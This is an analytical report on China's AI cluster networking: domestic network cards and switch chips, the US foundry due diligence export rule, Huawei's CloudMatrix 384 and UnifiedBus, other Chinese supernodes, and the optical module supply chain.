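Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker on the Entity List since 2019, has built a complete alternative to InfiniBand called scaleFabric. Sugon introduced it in December 2025 as part of a cluster design for 10,000 accelerators. It has its own 400 Gb/s network card and switch chip and does not use Ethernet. Sugon claims a delay of less than one microsecond at the card. This cannot be compared with the 2.8 microseconds DeepSeek measured for InfiniBand, because DeepSeek's figure covers the whole trip between two servers.

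If scaleFabric works as described, it could suit supercomputing centres that used to buy InfiniBand, many of which are already Sugon's customers. Its buyers would still depend on a single supplier for cards and switches. Operators such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which have spent years on RoCE, have less reason to adopt it.

Several start-ups make Ethernet cards and data-processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors for tasks such as storage and security. Cloud companies buy DPUs partly to free the main processor from this work.

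| Product | Speed | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia ConnectX-7 | 400 Gb/s | 7 nm | Shipping |
| Nvidia ConnectX-8 | 800 Gb/s | Undisclosed | Shipping |
| Sugon scaleFabric card | 400 Gb/s | Undisclosed | Introduced in December 2025 |
| Jaguar Microsystems DPU | 400 Gb/s | Undisclosed | Announced; sales unclear |
| Yusur K2 DPU | 200 Gb/s | 28 nm | Launched in 2022; an improved version followed in 2024 |
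| Yunsilicon RDMA cards | Up to 200 Gb/s | Undisclosed | On sale |

ZTE also has its own chip, Dinghai, which it uses in RDMA cards and DPUs. Huawei needs fewer separate cards for its AI clusters because it builds RDMA ports into its Ascend accelerators. Each Ascend 910C has 400 Gb/s of RDMA bandwidth, as much as a ConnectX-7 card.

Domestic cards are thus closer to Nvidia's in speed than Centec's switch chips are to Broadcom's. But peak speed is a poor guide to how a card performs when thousands of others send data at once, and no start-up has published results from a cluster on the scale of ByteDance's. Alibaba has published more about its FPGA-based Stellar card than the start-ups have about theirs.

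### The foundry due diligence rule

After a foundry such as TSMC makes a chip, a packaging company usually mounts and tests it. A foundry cannot easily tell from a design how fast the finished product will be, and its contract may forbid it to examine the design. A customer could therefore describe an AI accelerator as a harmless chip. In 2024, analysts found silicon made by TSMC inside a Huawei accelerator, although TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020.

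The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) replaced trust in the customer's description with things a foundry or packaging company can measure. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* presents it as a way for the agency to see directly what foundries make and for whom. The rule works in three steps:

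1. It covers logic chips made with a 16/14 nm process or anything more advanced, and those with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon.
2. When a foundry or packaging company wants to ship such a chip, the rule presumes that it is a data-centre accelerator under ECCN 3A090.a. A chip made in Taiwan can fall under the EAR because the foundry uses American technology.
3. Unless the company can rebut the presumption, it needs a licence wherever 3A090.a chips need one, including China.

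The rule gave companies three ways to rebut it. The first depends on who designed the chip. BIS named 33 approved designers, including Broadcom, Marvell, Nvidia and Cisco, and accepts their own statements about a chip's performance. Other designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries could count as "authorised" if they let the foundry report on them. BIS excluded companies from both groups if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in China.

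Chinese designers could also use the other two routes, which require the finished chip to have fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry could confirm the count if it packaged the chip itself outside China, or one of 24 approved packaging companies could confirm it. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory used in accelerators, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

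BIS estimates the number of transistors in a package by multiplying each chip's area by the highest number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the results. TSMC's 7 nm process fits about 90 million per square millimetre, so a 7 nm design reaches 30 billion at about 333 square millimetres (30,000 million divided by 90 million), even if SerDes with far fewer transistors take up much of that area.

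### How the rule catches network chips

A fast switch chip does hardly any of the arithmetic that defines an accelerator, but it can easily exceed the transistor limit. Nvidia's Quantum-2, an InfiniBand switch chip with 64 ports of 400 Gb/s, has 57 billion transistors on a 7 nm process, more than the 54 billion in Nvidia's A100 accelerator. Even under the original rule, TSMC would have needed a licence to supply a similar switch chip designed by a Chinese company.

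Network cards and older switch chips have far fewer transistors. The ConnectX-7 chip has about 8 billion. A 12.8T switch chip made on a 16 nm process would also stay under the limit of 30 billion. That process fits only about 29 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a single chip would need an area of more than 1,000 square millimetres to reach the limit, and standard lithography machines can expose no more than about 860 square millimetres at a time.

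The November 2026 rule on remote access removed this protection for Chinese designers. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains that the rule closed both transistor-count routes to designers in China and other countries of concern, and to designers elsewhere whose ultimate parent is based there. It also closed them to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from placing orders through shell companies. Only the approved and authorised designer route remains, and Chinese companies are not eligible for it.

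| Chip from an unlisted Chinese designer | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm network card chip | No licence under this rule | No licence under this rule |
| 7 nm card chip with 8 billion transistors | No licence if the count was confirmed | Licence |
| 16 nm, 12.8T switch chip | No licence if the count was confirmed | Licence |
| 7 nm switch chip with 57 billion transistors | Licence | Licence |

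The fastest switch chips already needed a licence, so the change affects network cards and smaller switch chips more. Designers on the Entity List, such as Centec, may face further restrictions.

Under the original rule, chip designers in allied countries would lose their authorised status after 13 April 2026 unless they had applied for approval, and applicants would keep it for only 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December.

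TSMC immediately halted affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained a US licence, according to two people cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). It will generally limit these customers to 28 nm and 40 nm, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, and check their owners, packaging companies and shipping routes. Neither the sources nor TSMC mentioned switch chips. Smartphone chips are a close comparison because they too can fall under the presumption without being built for AI in data centres. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) cites an industry source who expects Washington to license chips for consumer phones but fears long delays. BIS may be less willing to license a switch chip intended for AI clusters.

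A designer can still make a useful network card at 28 nm, such as Yusur's 200 Gb/s K2, but not a modern AI switch chip. Broadcom's 28 nm switch chip from 2014 carried 3.2 Tb/s, equal to eight ports of 400 Gb/s. Better design could improve on that, but not by the factor of eight or sixteen that a modern chip would need.

The rules now treat American chips more leniently than Chinese ones. Broadcom is an approved designer, so this presumption does not apply when TSMC makes its 102.4T chip, and Broadcom can normally sell the chip to an ordinary civilian buyer in China without a licence. But TSMC needs a licence to supply a Chinese start-up with a 12.8T chip, which has an eighth of the capacity. This makes it harder for Chinese switch makers to stop using Broadcom's chips, regardless of what Beijing tells state-run data centres to buy.

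### Making network chips at SMIC

SMIC began producing 14 nm chips in 2019 and later introduced a 7 nm-class process. Huawei's phones have since used chips made with a denser process. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced chips. SMIC therefore has to expose the finest layers several times with older machines, which raises costs and ruins more chips.

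Broadcom made a 12.8T switch chip at 16 nm and a 25.6T chip at 7 nm, so SMIC should be able to make chips with either capacity. Broadcom moved to 5 nm for 51.2T. A designer could try to reach that capacity at SMIC with a larger or less efficient 7 nm chip, or by joining several pieces of silicon in one package. Huawei, which cannot use TSMC, may already use one of these approaches for its 51.2T switches, but it has not said who makes the chips.

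Every wafer (the disc of silicon on which a foundry makes chips) that SMIC uses for a network chip is one it cannot use for accelerators. Three Nvidia chips from the 7 nm generation give a sense of the trade-off. For a three-tier cluster of 8,192 accelerators:

- The accelerators would contain about 444 trillion transistors (8,192 × 54.2 billion).
- The network cards would contain about 66 trillion (8,192 × 8 billion).
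- The 640 switch chips would contain about 36 trillion (640 × 57 billion).

If wafer area is roughly proportional to transistor count, the switches need about 8% as much 7 nm capacity as the accelerators, or 5% with DeepSeek's parallel planes, and the network cards need about 15%. Designers could move the cards to 14 nm or 28 nm. They could also build the RDMA circuits into the accelerator, as Huawei does, which takes less silicon than a separate card.

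Defects could raise the switches' share. An accelerator has many identical cores, so its maker can turn off a few faulty ones and still sell the chip. A switch chip also repeats many circuits, but a fault in the shared part that moves data between ports can ruin the whole chip.

Even so, limited manufacturing capacity alone would not prevent China from making switch chips for its clusters. An operator would gain little from a few per cent more accelerators if it could not connect them. But Huawei stands to benefit more than a start-up, because it can weigh accelerators against switches within one company, while a start-up has to compete for capacity at SMIC with customers that place far larger orders.

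Competition for space on SMIC's most advanced lines is likely to increase. Some Chinese accelerator designers had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November, according to The Straits Times. Many of them will now want the same SMIC lines as the network-chip designers who have lost access to TSMC. Designers who move a chip from TSMC also have to adapt it to SMIC's process and test it again, which usually takes a year or more.

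## How do Huawei and other Chinese makers connect domestic accelerators?

Chinese companies increasingly sell domestic accelerators as supernodes. Huawei has gone furthest with its CloudMatrix 384, which uses the company's own switches and network protocol to join 384 Ascend 910C accelerators in one scale-up network. That is more than five times as many accelerators as in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, but each Ascend has less than a third of the computing power of an accelerator in that rack, so Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more of them. Tests suggest that the network helps Ascend chips run large models efficiently, but it cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

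### Inside CloudMatrix 384

The most detailed description comes from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Huawei and the cloud company SiliconFlow. The CloudMatrix384 system has 384 accelerators and 192 of Huawei's Kunpeng processors in 48 servers. The servers fill 12 racks, and four more racks hold switches. Huawei sells the hardware as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD and uses the CloudMatrix name for its cloud service.

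The system has three separate networks, which Huawei calls planes:

- The UnifiedBus (UB) plane is the scale-up network. It connects all the accelerators and processors, and lets each of them read and write the others' memory.
- The RDMA plane is the scale-out network. It uses RoCE to connect accelerators in different supernodes.
- The VPC (virtual private cloud) plane connects the servers to storage, management software and the rest of the data centre.

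Eric Xu (2025), then Huawei's rotating chairman, said in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that the next Ascend generation would have 2 TB/s of scale-up bandwidth, 2.5 times that of the 910C. The 910C therefore has about 800 GB/s, or 400 GB/s each way. The total is twice the H800's NVLink bandwidth, and the one-way figure is eight times the 50 GB/s that each Ascend has on the RDMA plane.

The UB plane has two tiers of switches. Each Ascend 910C consists of two dies (pieces of silicon), and each die has seven connections to the UB plane, so the eight accelerators in a server have 112 in total. Seven switch chips inside the server form the first tier. Each has 16 uplinks, also 112 in total, so all the accelerators can send data out of the server at full speed.

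The four switch racks hold the second tier, which consists of seven groups of 16 switch chips. Each of a server's seven switch chips connects to a different group, with one link to every chip in that group. A second-tier chip has 48 ports, one for each server, so this design can't grow beyond 48 servers, or 384 accelerators, without switch chips that have more ports or another tier.

The UB plane needs 448 switch chips, with 336 in the servers and 112 in the switch racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 uses 18. These switches let an Ascend communicate with an accelerator in another server almost as fast as with one in its own. Zuo's group found that crossing between servers reduced bandwidth by less than 3% and added less than one microsecond of latency. By comparison, bandwidth in DeepSeek's H800 cluster fell from 200 to 50 GB/s when data left the server.

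### How fast it runs DeepSeek's model

Zuo and colleagues tested the system with DeepSeek-R1, which has the same structure as DeepSeek-V3. They used 256 of the 384 accelerators, 96 to process prompts and 160 to generate answers. Those 160 accelerators have 320 dies, enough to give each copy of an expert its own die.

The engineers timed the two exchanges each layer needs, one to the experts and one back, and compared the times with DeepSeek's published results for H800s connected by RDMA cards. A participant is one Ascend die or one H800.

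| Exchange | Participants | H800 cluster | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending tokens to experts | 8 | 163 µs | 116 µs |
| Sending tokens to experts | 256 | 194 µs | 152 µs |
| Collecting results | 8 | 318 µs | 118 µs |
| Collecting results | 256 | 360 µs | 149 µs |

CloudMatrix was faster in every case, but the H800s were using their scale-out network. An NVL72 would carry the same exchange over its scale-up network, NVLink, so these results do not show that Huawei's scale-up network is better than Nvidia's latest. Huawei's software also left much of the bandwidth unused. When 256 dies sent tokens to one another, each reached 54 GB/s of the roughly 200 GB/s available.

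The next table gives the speed of the whole system in tokens per second per accelerator. SGLang is open-source software for running language models.

| System | Reading prompts | Generating answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service on H800s | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| DeepSeek's test on H800s | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| SGLang on H100s | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 5,655 | 1,943 |

An Ascend 910C is thus roughly comparable to an H800 at this task, although its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is only about three-quarters as high. Zuo's group emphasises tokens generated per unit of peak computing power, where CloudMatrix is 10% to 39% ahead. That measure makes the Ascend look better than it should, because generating answers often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, and the two chips have similar memory bandwidth.

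The generation figures are for a limit of about 50 milliseconds per token for each user. When the engineers tightened the limit to 15 milliseconds, the system had to handle fewer requests at once, and its output fell to 538 tokens per second per accelerator.

Two other tests isolate the effect of the network better. Services often store the intermediate results of earlier prompts to avoid recalculating them. Fetching these over the UB plane instead of the VPC plane let the system read prompts up to 52% faster. In the other test, overlapping communication with computation sped up answer generation by only 6% to 9%, compared with the 35% that SGLang's developers reported on H100s. Zuo's group attributes the smaller gain to the UB plane, which left less time spent waiting for communication that the overlap could hide.

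Huawei has since used the system to run models from several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot (the developer of Kimi) and Alibaba. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (xDeepServe team, 2025) reports a peak of 2,400 tokens per second per chip at about 50 milliseconds per token. For most customers, the service aims for a faster 35 milliseconds per token, which usually lowers total output.

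### Comparison with Nvidia's NVL72

CloudMatrix 384 has more computing power and memory than an NVL72, but it is a much larger machine. It fills 16 racks, while the NVL72 fills one. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives it 300 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic and more than 3.6 times the NVL72's memory (Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*). heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* gives the NVL72 180 petaflops. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts the power consumption at 559 kW and 145 kW. Dividing by the number of accelerators reverses most of the comparison:

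| CloudMatrix 384 as a multiple of NVL72 | Per system | Per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit computing power | 1.7 | 0.31 |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 | 0.68 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Scale-up bandwidth | 2.4 | 0.44 |
| Power consumption | 3.9 | 0.72 |

Huawei's chips lag most in computing power and less in bandwidth. Per unit of computing power, an Ascend 910C has about 40% more scale-up bandwidth than an accelerator in the NVL72. This supports Patel and colleagues' view that Huawei's advantage is in the system, not the chip.

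The comparison also depends on the number format. The Ascend 910C has no 4-bit arithmetic, while the NVL72's data sheet lists 1,440 petaflops in that format. This figure assumes the chip can skip half the values because they are zero. Without that assumption, the 4-bit figure is 720 petaflops, still more than CloudMatrix's roughly 580 in 8-bit arithmetic.

Nvidia connects the NVL72 with copper cables, but CloudMatrix spans 16 racks and needs optical links. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical modules in it, each rated at 400 Gb/s. Tom's Hardware gives the same number but rates each module at 800 Gb/s. The wiring that Zuo's group describes fits the lower speed. The two tiers of UB switches are joined by 5,376 links, and each link carries a little over 200 Gb/s. If a 400 Gb/s module carries two links, and every link needs a module at both ends, the UB plane needs 5,376 modules, or 14 per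 accelerator. The remaining 1,536 modules, four per accelerator, would be enough for a two-tier RoCE network.

### The UnifiedBus protocol

Clusters of Nvidia accelerators usually combine PCIe inside the server with NVLink and either InfiniBand or RoCE, and data often has to pass from one protocol to another. Huawei's UnifiedBus replaces all of these with a single protocol, so the company can use the same connection circuits in its accelerators, processors and switches.

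The protocol gives an accelerator two ways to reach remote memory. The accelerator can read or write a small piece of data directly, almost as if it were in its own memory, which avoids the time needed to set up a transfer. For large blocks, separate circuits copy the data while the accelerator continues computing. xDeepServe used the direct method for small messages, and transfers of less than 1 MB between servers took under 20 microseconds, including the software steps at both ends.

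Sharing one protocol also lets software combine memory from the whole supernode. Zuo's group calculated how long eight copies of a 671-billion-parameter model take to load when they start at once. Loading takes about 2,560 seconds if each copy reads the model from the same cloud storage, but about 320 seconds if they load it once into shared memory and distribute it over the UB plane.

Huawei began work on UnifiedBus in 2019. Xu said at Huawei's 2025 conference that the company had concentrated on connecting chips because it lacked access to advanced manufacturing processes. He also published the UnifiedBus 2.0 specification and invited other companies to use it. A variant called UBoE carries UnifiedBus traffic over Ethernet, so customers can use their existing Ethernet switches to link supernodes.

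### The UB-Mesh design

A network like CloudMatrix's, in which switches carry all the traffic, gets expensive as it grows. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheaper design that connects most neighbouring accelerators directly. The design is based on the traffic from training one of Huawei's large models. Tensor parallelism produced 53% of the traffic, and sequence parallelism, which divides a long text among accelerators, produced another 44%. Both usually involve small groups of accelerators that can sit close together. Exchanging gradients between copies of the model made up only about 1%.

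The design has four levels of direct connections, followed by switches:

1. Eight accelerators share a board, and each has a direct link to the other seven.
2. A rack holds eight boards. Each accelerator also has a link to the one in the same position on every other board.
3. Four racks in a row connect directly to one another.
4. Four such rows form a group of 16 racks, in which each rack also connects to the other racks in its column. The group has 16 × 64 = 1,024 accelerators.

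Inside a rack, each of the 64 accelerators can reach any other directly or through one neighbour. Small switches connect the accelerators to processors, other racks and a spare accelerator that can replace one that fails. Larger switches join up to eight groups of 1,024 accelerators, for a total of 8,192.

#### Where the savings come from

Liao's group calculated that UB-Mesh would need 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules than a full fat tree. About 94% of its cables would be copper. The network's share of the system's purchase cost would fall from 67% to 20%, and training would be at most 7% slower.

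The group's main claim is that UB-Mesh is 2.04 times as cost-effective. The calculation starts with the total cost of buying and running the fat-tree system, of which equipment makes up about 70% and operation about 30%. UB-Mesh cuts the equipment cost by a factor of 2.46 and the operating cost by about 35%. Its total cost is therefore

0.70/2.46 + 0.30 × 0.65 ≈ 0.48

of the fat tree's. At equal speed, that would make it 2.08 times as cost-effective, and the slightly slower training brings the figure down to about 2.04.

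UB-Mesh's cost saving depends heavily on the network it is compared with. The fat tree in this calculation uses switches to give every accelerator its full bandwidth to every other one. Few operators would build that for 8,192 accelerators instead of separate scale-up and scale-out networks. Compared with the most similar alternative, which connects accelerators directly inside each rack and uses switches between racks, UB-Mesh reduced equipment cost by a factor of only 1.18, or about 15%.

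The performance results come from Huawei's own simulator, which its engineers checked against prototype hardware, and the costs come from its internal figures. Outsiders can't reproduce either. The results also depend on the traffic pattern. Expert parallelism made up less than 2% of the traffic in Huawei's example, but CloudMatrix spreads DeepSeek-R1's experts over 320 dies when it generates answers. Liao and colleagues describe ways to send such traffic over several paths at once, but their main tests cover training.

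### What Huawei has shipped

Like UB-Mesh, Huawei's next supernode, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, has 64 accelerators per rack and a maximum of 8,192. It uses optical links between racks, whereas UB-Mesh would use copper for many of the shorter distances, so the 93% saving on optical modules probably does not apply to it. At full size, it would have 128 racks of accelerators and 32 of network equipment.

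When Xu announced it in September 2025, he promised the full system for the fourth quarter of 2026. The record since then shows steady progress, though most of the figures come from Huawei:

| Date | Ascend 910C supernodes | Ascend 950 supernodes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | More than 300 deployed | Announced |
| March 2026 | | Presented to foreign buyers in Barcelona |
| July 2026 | More than 750 deployed | 1,024-accelerator system on display in Shanghai |
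| September 2026 | More than 1,000 deployed | In commercial use |

Huawei (2026) announced the Barcelona launch in a press release. Li (2026), in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*, describes the Shanghai exhibit as the first public display of the Atlas 950. 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, describes the exhibit as 16 racks of accelerators, an eighth of the maximum. The September figures appear in TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

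The systems "in commercial use" could be much smaller than the one on display. Huawei also sells an air-cooled supernode, the Atlas 850E, that connects up to 96 accelerators. Its cloud division planned to offer Ascend 950 clusters in China from 30 September and abroad from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). In late October, a Huawei engineer at a South African conference said a product called Atlas AI was still due to launch towards the end of the year (Gibson, 2026, *Huawei shakes up AI with new server architecture*).

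By December 2026, Huawei had sold the older supernode in large numbers and begun to sell Ascend 950 systems. There is no good public evidence that a customer is running 8,192 Ascend 950s as one supernode, or that one is running the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, a planned combination of 64 full-size supernodes with more than 520,000 accelerators in total.

Huawei has also changed its plans for the following generation. In 2025 it promised the Ascend 960 chip for the end of 2027, in a supernode of up to 15,488 chips. It now plans to release the first version of the chip in the first quarter of 2027 and has announced a smaller supernode, the Atlas 960E, with up to 4,096 chips. The Atlas 960E would match the 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops) of 8-bit computing power of a full-size Atlas 950 with fewer chips, because each chip is about twice as fast.

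The Atlas 960E replaces plug-in optical modules with Hi-ONE, an optical unit mounted close to the chip it serves. Huawei (2026) estimates that 5,500 Hi-ONE units can replace 48,000 modules of 800 Gb/s and save more than 550 kW. TechNode reports 40,000 modules instead. Each Hi-ONE carries 7.2 Tb/s, so 5,500 carry 39,600 Tb/s, which is closer to the capacity of 48,000 modules (38,400 Tb/s) than to that of 40,000 (32,000 Tb/s).

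### Other Chinese supernodes

*China AI compute race enters supernode era* (Li, 2026) describes how demand from cloud companies and model developers has drawn much of the industry towards supernodes. ZTE and the accelerator designers Biren and Iluvatar also showed supernodes in Shanghai in July 2026. Most of Huawei's competitors connect fewer accelerators and have published far less about performance.

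| Company | Supernode | Accelerators | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Panjiu AL128 | 128 per rack | Presented in September 2025 |
| Baidu | Tianchi 256 and Tianchi 512 | 256 and 512 | Announced in November 2025 for 2026 |
| Sugon | scaleX640 | 640 in one cabinet | Presented in November 2025 |
| ZTE | Several models | Varies | On display in July 2026 |
| H3C | UniPoD | 64 in an early model | Launched in 2025 |

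Baidu uses accelerators from its own chip business, Kunlunxin. H3C, which has no AI chip of its own, builds systems for other companies' accelerators. Sugon's design for 10,000 accelerators combines 16 of its cabinets and uses its scaleFabric network.

These companies do not share a scale-up protocol. Alibaba developed ALink and made part of it compatible with UALink, an open standard backed by AMD and other American companies. China Mobile leads a group that promotes OISA. ZTE has OLink, and Tencent and its partners designed ETH-X around Ethernet. Huawei would like them to adopt UnifiedBus, but its competitors have reason not to depend on a standard Huawei controls.

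Support for a protocol has to be built into an accelerator's circuits, so the designer must choose one years before the chip goes on sale. Each new protocol may also need its own switch chip, which a small designer might not sell enough accelerators to pay for. Ethernet avoids this problem because Ethernet switch chips already exist, but the fastest ones available to most Chinese companies come from Broadcom. A supernode with Chinese accelerators could therefore still depend on American switch chips, though Huawei's does not.

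### Can the network make up for weaker chips?

Huawei's leaders have based their AI strategy on this idea. Xu argued in an interview that chips are only part of the company's computing power and that its strategy is to combine them into supernodes and larger clusters (Sun (2025), in *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair*). 陶 makes a similar argument and estimates that Chinese chips trail Nvidia's by eight to ten years on some measures.

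A simple formula helps to separate what a network can and can't do:

useful computing power = N × P × u

N is the number of accelerators, P is the peak speed of each, and u is the share of that speed the job uses. A better network raises u and keeps it from falling as N grows. It does not change P, and u can't exceed 100%.

An Ascend 910C has a peak 16-bit throughput of about 0.78 petaflops, compared with 2.5 for an accelerator in Nvidia's NVL72. At equal utilization, Huawei needs 3.2 Ascends to match each Nvidia accelerator. If a better network raised the Ascends' utilization from 30% to 44% while Nvidia's stayed at 30%, Huawei would still need about 2.2. The better network would reduce the number of Ascends needed by nearly a third, but it would not close the gap.

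That gap is likely to grow. Xu said an Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 56.8 times as many accelerators as Nvidia's planned NVL144 and 6.7 times its computing power. Each Ascend 950 would then have about 12% of the computing power of each NVL144 accelerator. Nvidia counts the two dies in each package as separate accelerators, so the figure per package is about 6%.

The case for Huawei's approach is strongest for running finished models, which takes a lot of memory and bandwidth, and CloudMatrix has plenty of both. Training is harder because it requires more computation and must keep thousands of accelerators synchronized for weeks.

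#### Models trained on Ascend clusters

Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend accelerators at more than 50% of their peak speed. That is a good result, but Pangu Ultra uses all its parameters for every token, so it avoids the traffic between experts that DeepSeek's models create.

Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE is a closer match for DeepSeek-V3. Zuo and colleagues note that it has 718 billion parameters and uses eight of 256 experts in each layer. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascends at 30% of their peak speed, compared with 44% for DeepSeek-V3 on H800s. The gap suggests that Ascend clusters were less efficient at training this type of model, although other differences between the jobs could explain part of it.

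Both Pangu models appear to have used ordinary eight-accelerator servers connected by RoCE. They show that Chinese accelerators can train large models without a supernode, but not how much a supernode would help. 陶 says the 910C supernode can train leading models on its own, but does not give the size or speed of a training job.

Results from other companies are mixed. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, announced in January 2026 that it had trained its image model GLM-Image entirely on Ascend hardware. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascends but returned to Nvidia chips after persistent technical problems. According to that report, DeepSeek still planned to use Ascends to run the model.

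#### Power

CloudMatrix uses about 2.3 times as much electricity as an NVL72 for the same 16-bit computing power, based on Tom's Hardware's figures. Patel and colleagues put the ratio at 2.5. They argue that this matters less in China, which has expanded its electricity supply quickly and where chips are scarcer than electricity.

The extra electricity that Huawei's CloudMatrix uses costs little compared with the hardware. CloudMatrix needs about 335 kW to match the 180 petaflops of Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 190 kW more than the NVL72 needs. Running at that level all year would use an extra 1.7 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about 830,000 yuan at an assumed price of half a yuan per kilowatt-hour. An NVL72 costs millions of dollars. The difference matters more in a data centre with a fixed power supply, which could run less than half as much computing power with CloudMatrix as with NVL72s.

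#### Reliability

Connecting more chips also adds parts that can fail. Liao's group estimated that a conventional optical network for 8,192 accelerators would have 633 failures a year, or one every 13.8 hours. Optical links and modules would cause 574 of them. UB-Mesh would cut the total to 89, mainly by using copper.

CloudMatrix depends heavily on optics. Patel and colleagues note that Nvidia decided against making a 256-accelerator supernode in 2022, partly because its optical modules made it expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei has tried to make its systems tolerate optical failures. Each Ascend 910C has 14 links to the UB plane, so it can lose one and continue with less bandwidth. For the Atlas 950, Xu described a system that can detect a faulty optical path and switch to another within hundreds of nanoseconds. He claimed a hundredfold improvement in the reliability of optical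 links, but Huawei has not published failure records from customers' systems to confirm this.

Llama 3.1's training on 16,000 accelerators was interrupted 419 times in 54 days. 陶 cites these interruptions as evidence against connecting ordinary servers over Ethernet, but Meta traced only 35 of them to network switches and cables. Faulty accelerators and their memory caused many more, which a supernode would not prevent. A supernode might even need more repairs for the same computing power, because it has more accelerators that can fail.

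#### Software

The network is useful only if software can divide a job efficiently among hundreds of chips. The xDeepServe team had to write a new communication library to make full use of CloudMatrix's shared memory. Early versions of the service restarted the whole cluster after a fault, but later ones can replace individual parts and recompute only the affected tokens.

Large AI companies have the resources for this kind of work, often with help from Huawei's engineers. For smaller customers, moving away from Nvidia's software may be the bigger obstacle. Huawei has published most of the code for CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, and 陶 reports that the project's community has more than 3,500 active developers a month. Epoch AI, a research group, says Huawei's plans depend partly on its software maturing, along with faster chips and much larger supernodes.

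#### Limited chip output

A strategy of using more chips depends on production capacity. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. These would have about as much 16-bit computing power as 188,000 of the NVL72's accelerators, or 2,600 NVL72 racks. Production long relied on foreign parts. Patel and colleagues found that most 910Cs contained stockpiled Samsung memory and TSMC dies that Huawei had obtained through another company.

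Larger supernodes leave fewer accelerators unused between jobs. When Zuo's group simulated jobs of different sizes, customers could use more than 94% of the accelerators in supernodes of 384 but less than 91% in supernodes of 224. The difference adds about as much usable capacity as a 4% increase in chip production.

Switch chips can also compete with accelerators for foundry capacity. A CloudMatrix uses 448 switch chips to connect the 768 dies in its accelerators, though the switch chips may be much smaller than those dies or made on an older process.

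## Who supplies the optical links, and who depends on whom?

China is stronger in optics than in any other part of the AI network. Chinese companies ship about two-thirds of the world's optical modules, including to the largest American cloud companies. But the fastest of these modules contain signal-processing chips and lasers mainly from American and Japanese companies. In August 2026 it emerged that the Trump administration wanted to ban imports of new Chinese modules, but it had not done so by mid-November.

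### Inside an optical module

A typical 800 Gb/s module has eight lanes in each direction, each carrying 100 Gb/s. It sends data in four steps:

1. A digital signal processor (DSP) receives the electrical signals from the switch chip and corrects the distortion they picked up on the circuit board.
2. A laser produces a steady beam of light.
3. A modulator varies the beam's brightness to encode the data.
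4. A lens focuses the light into a fibre.

In the module at the far end, a detector turns the light back into an electrical signal, and another DSP recovers the data. A metal housing protects the parts and carries away their heat.

Lasers and modulators come in two main combinations. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) has both on one piece of indium phosphide, a semiconductor that emits light well, and each lane needs its own EML. In silicon photonics, the modulators sit on a silicon chip, and one separate continuous laser can feed several of them. Links of up to about 100 metres can also use cheaper lasers that need no modulator.

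The choice between EMLs and silicon photonics greatly affects how many lasers a cluster needs. A two-tier network for 8,192 accelerators, like the one described earlier, has 16,384 links. If all of them are optical, they need 32,768 modules, and a 400 Gb/s module has four lanes. That takes 131,072 lasers with EMLs, one per lane, but only 32,768 with silicon photonics if each laser feeds four lanes.

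| Part | Leading suppliers | Position of Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| DSP | Marvell and Broadcom (US) | Weak in the fastest modules |
| EML | Lumentum, Coherent and Broadcom (US); Mitsubishi Electric and Sumitomo Electric (Japan) | Some production, mostly at lower speeds |
| Continuous laser | American and Japanese laser makers; Yuanjie (China) | Growing sales |
| Silicon modulator | Designed by module makers and chip companies; made by foundries such as Tower (Israel) and TSMC | Strong in design, but partly dependent on foreign foundries |
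| Lens and fibre connector | TFC (China) and various Japanese companies | Strong |
| Housing | Many metalworking companies, largely in China | Strong |

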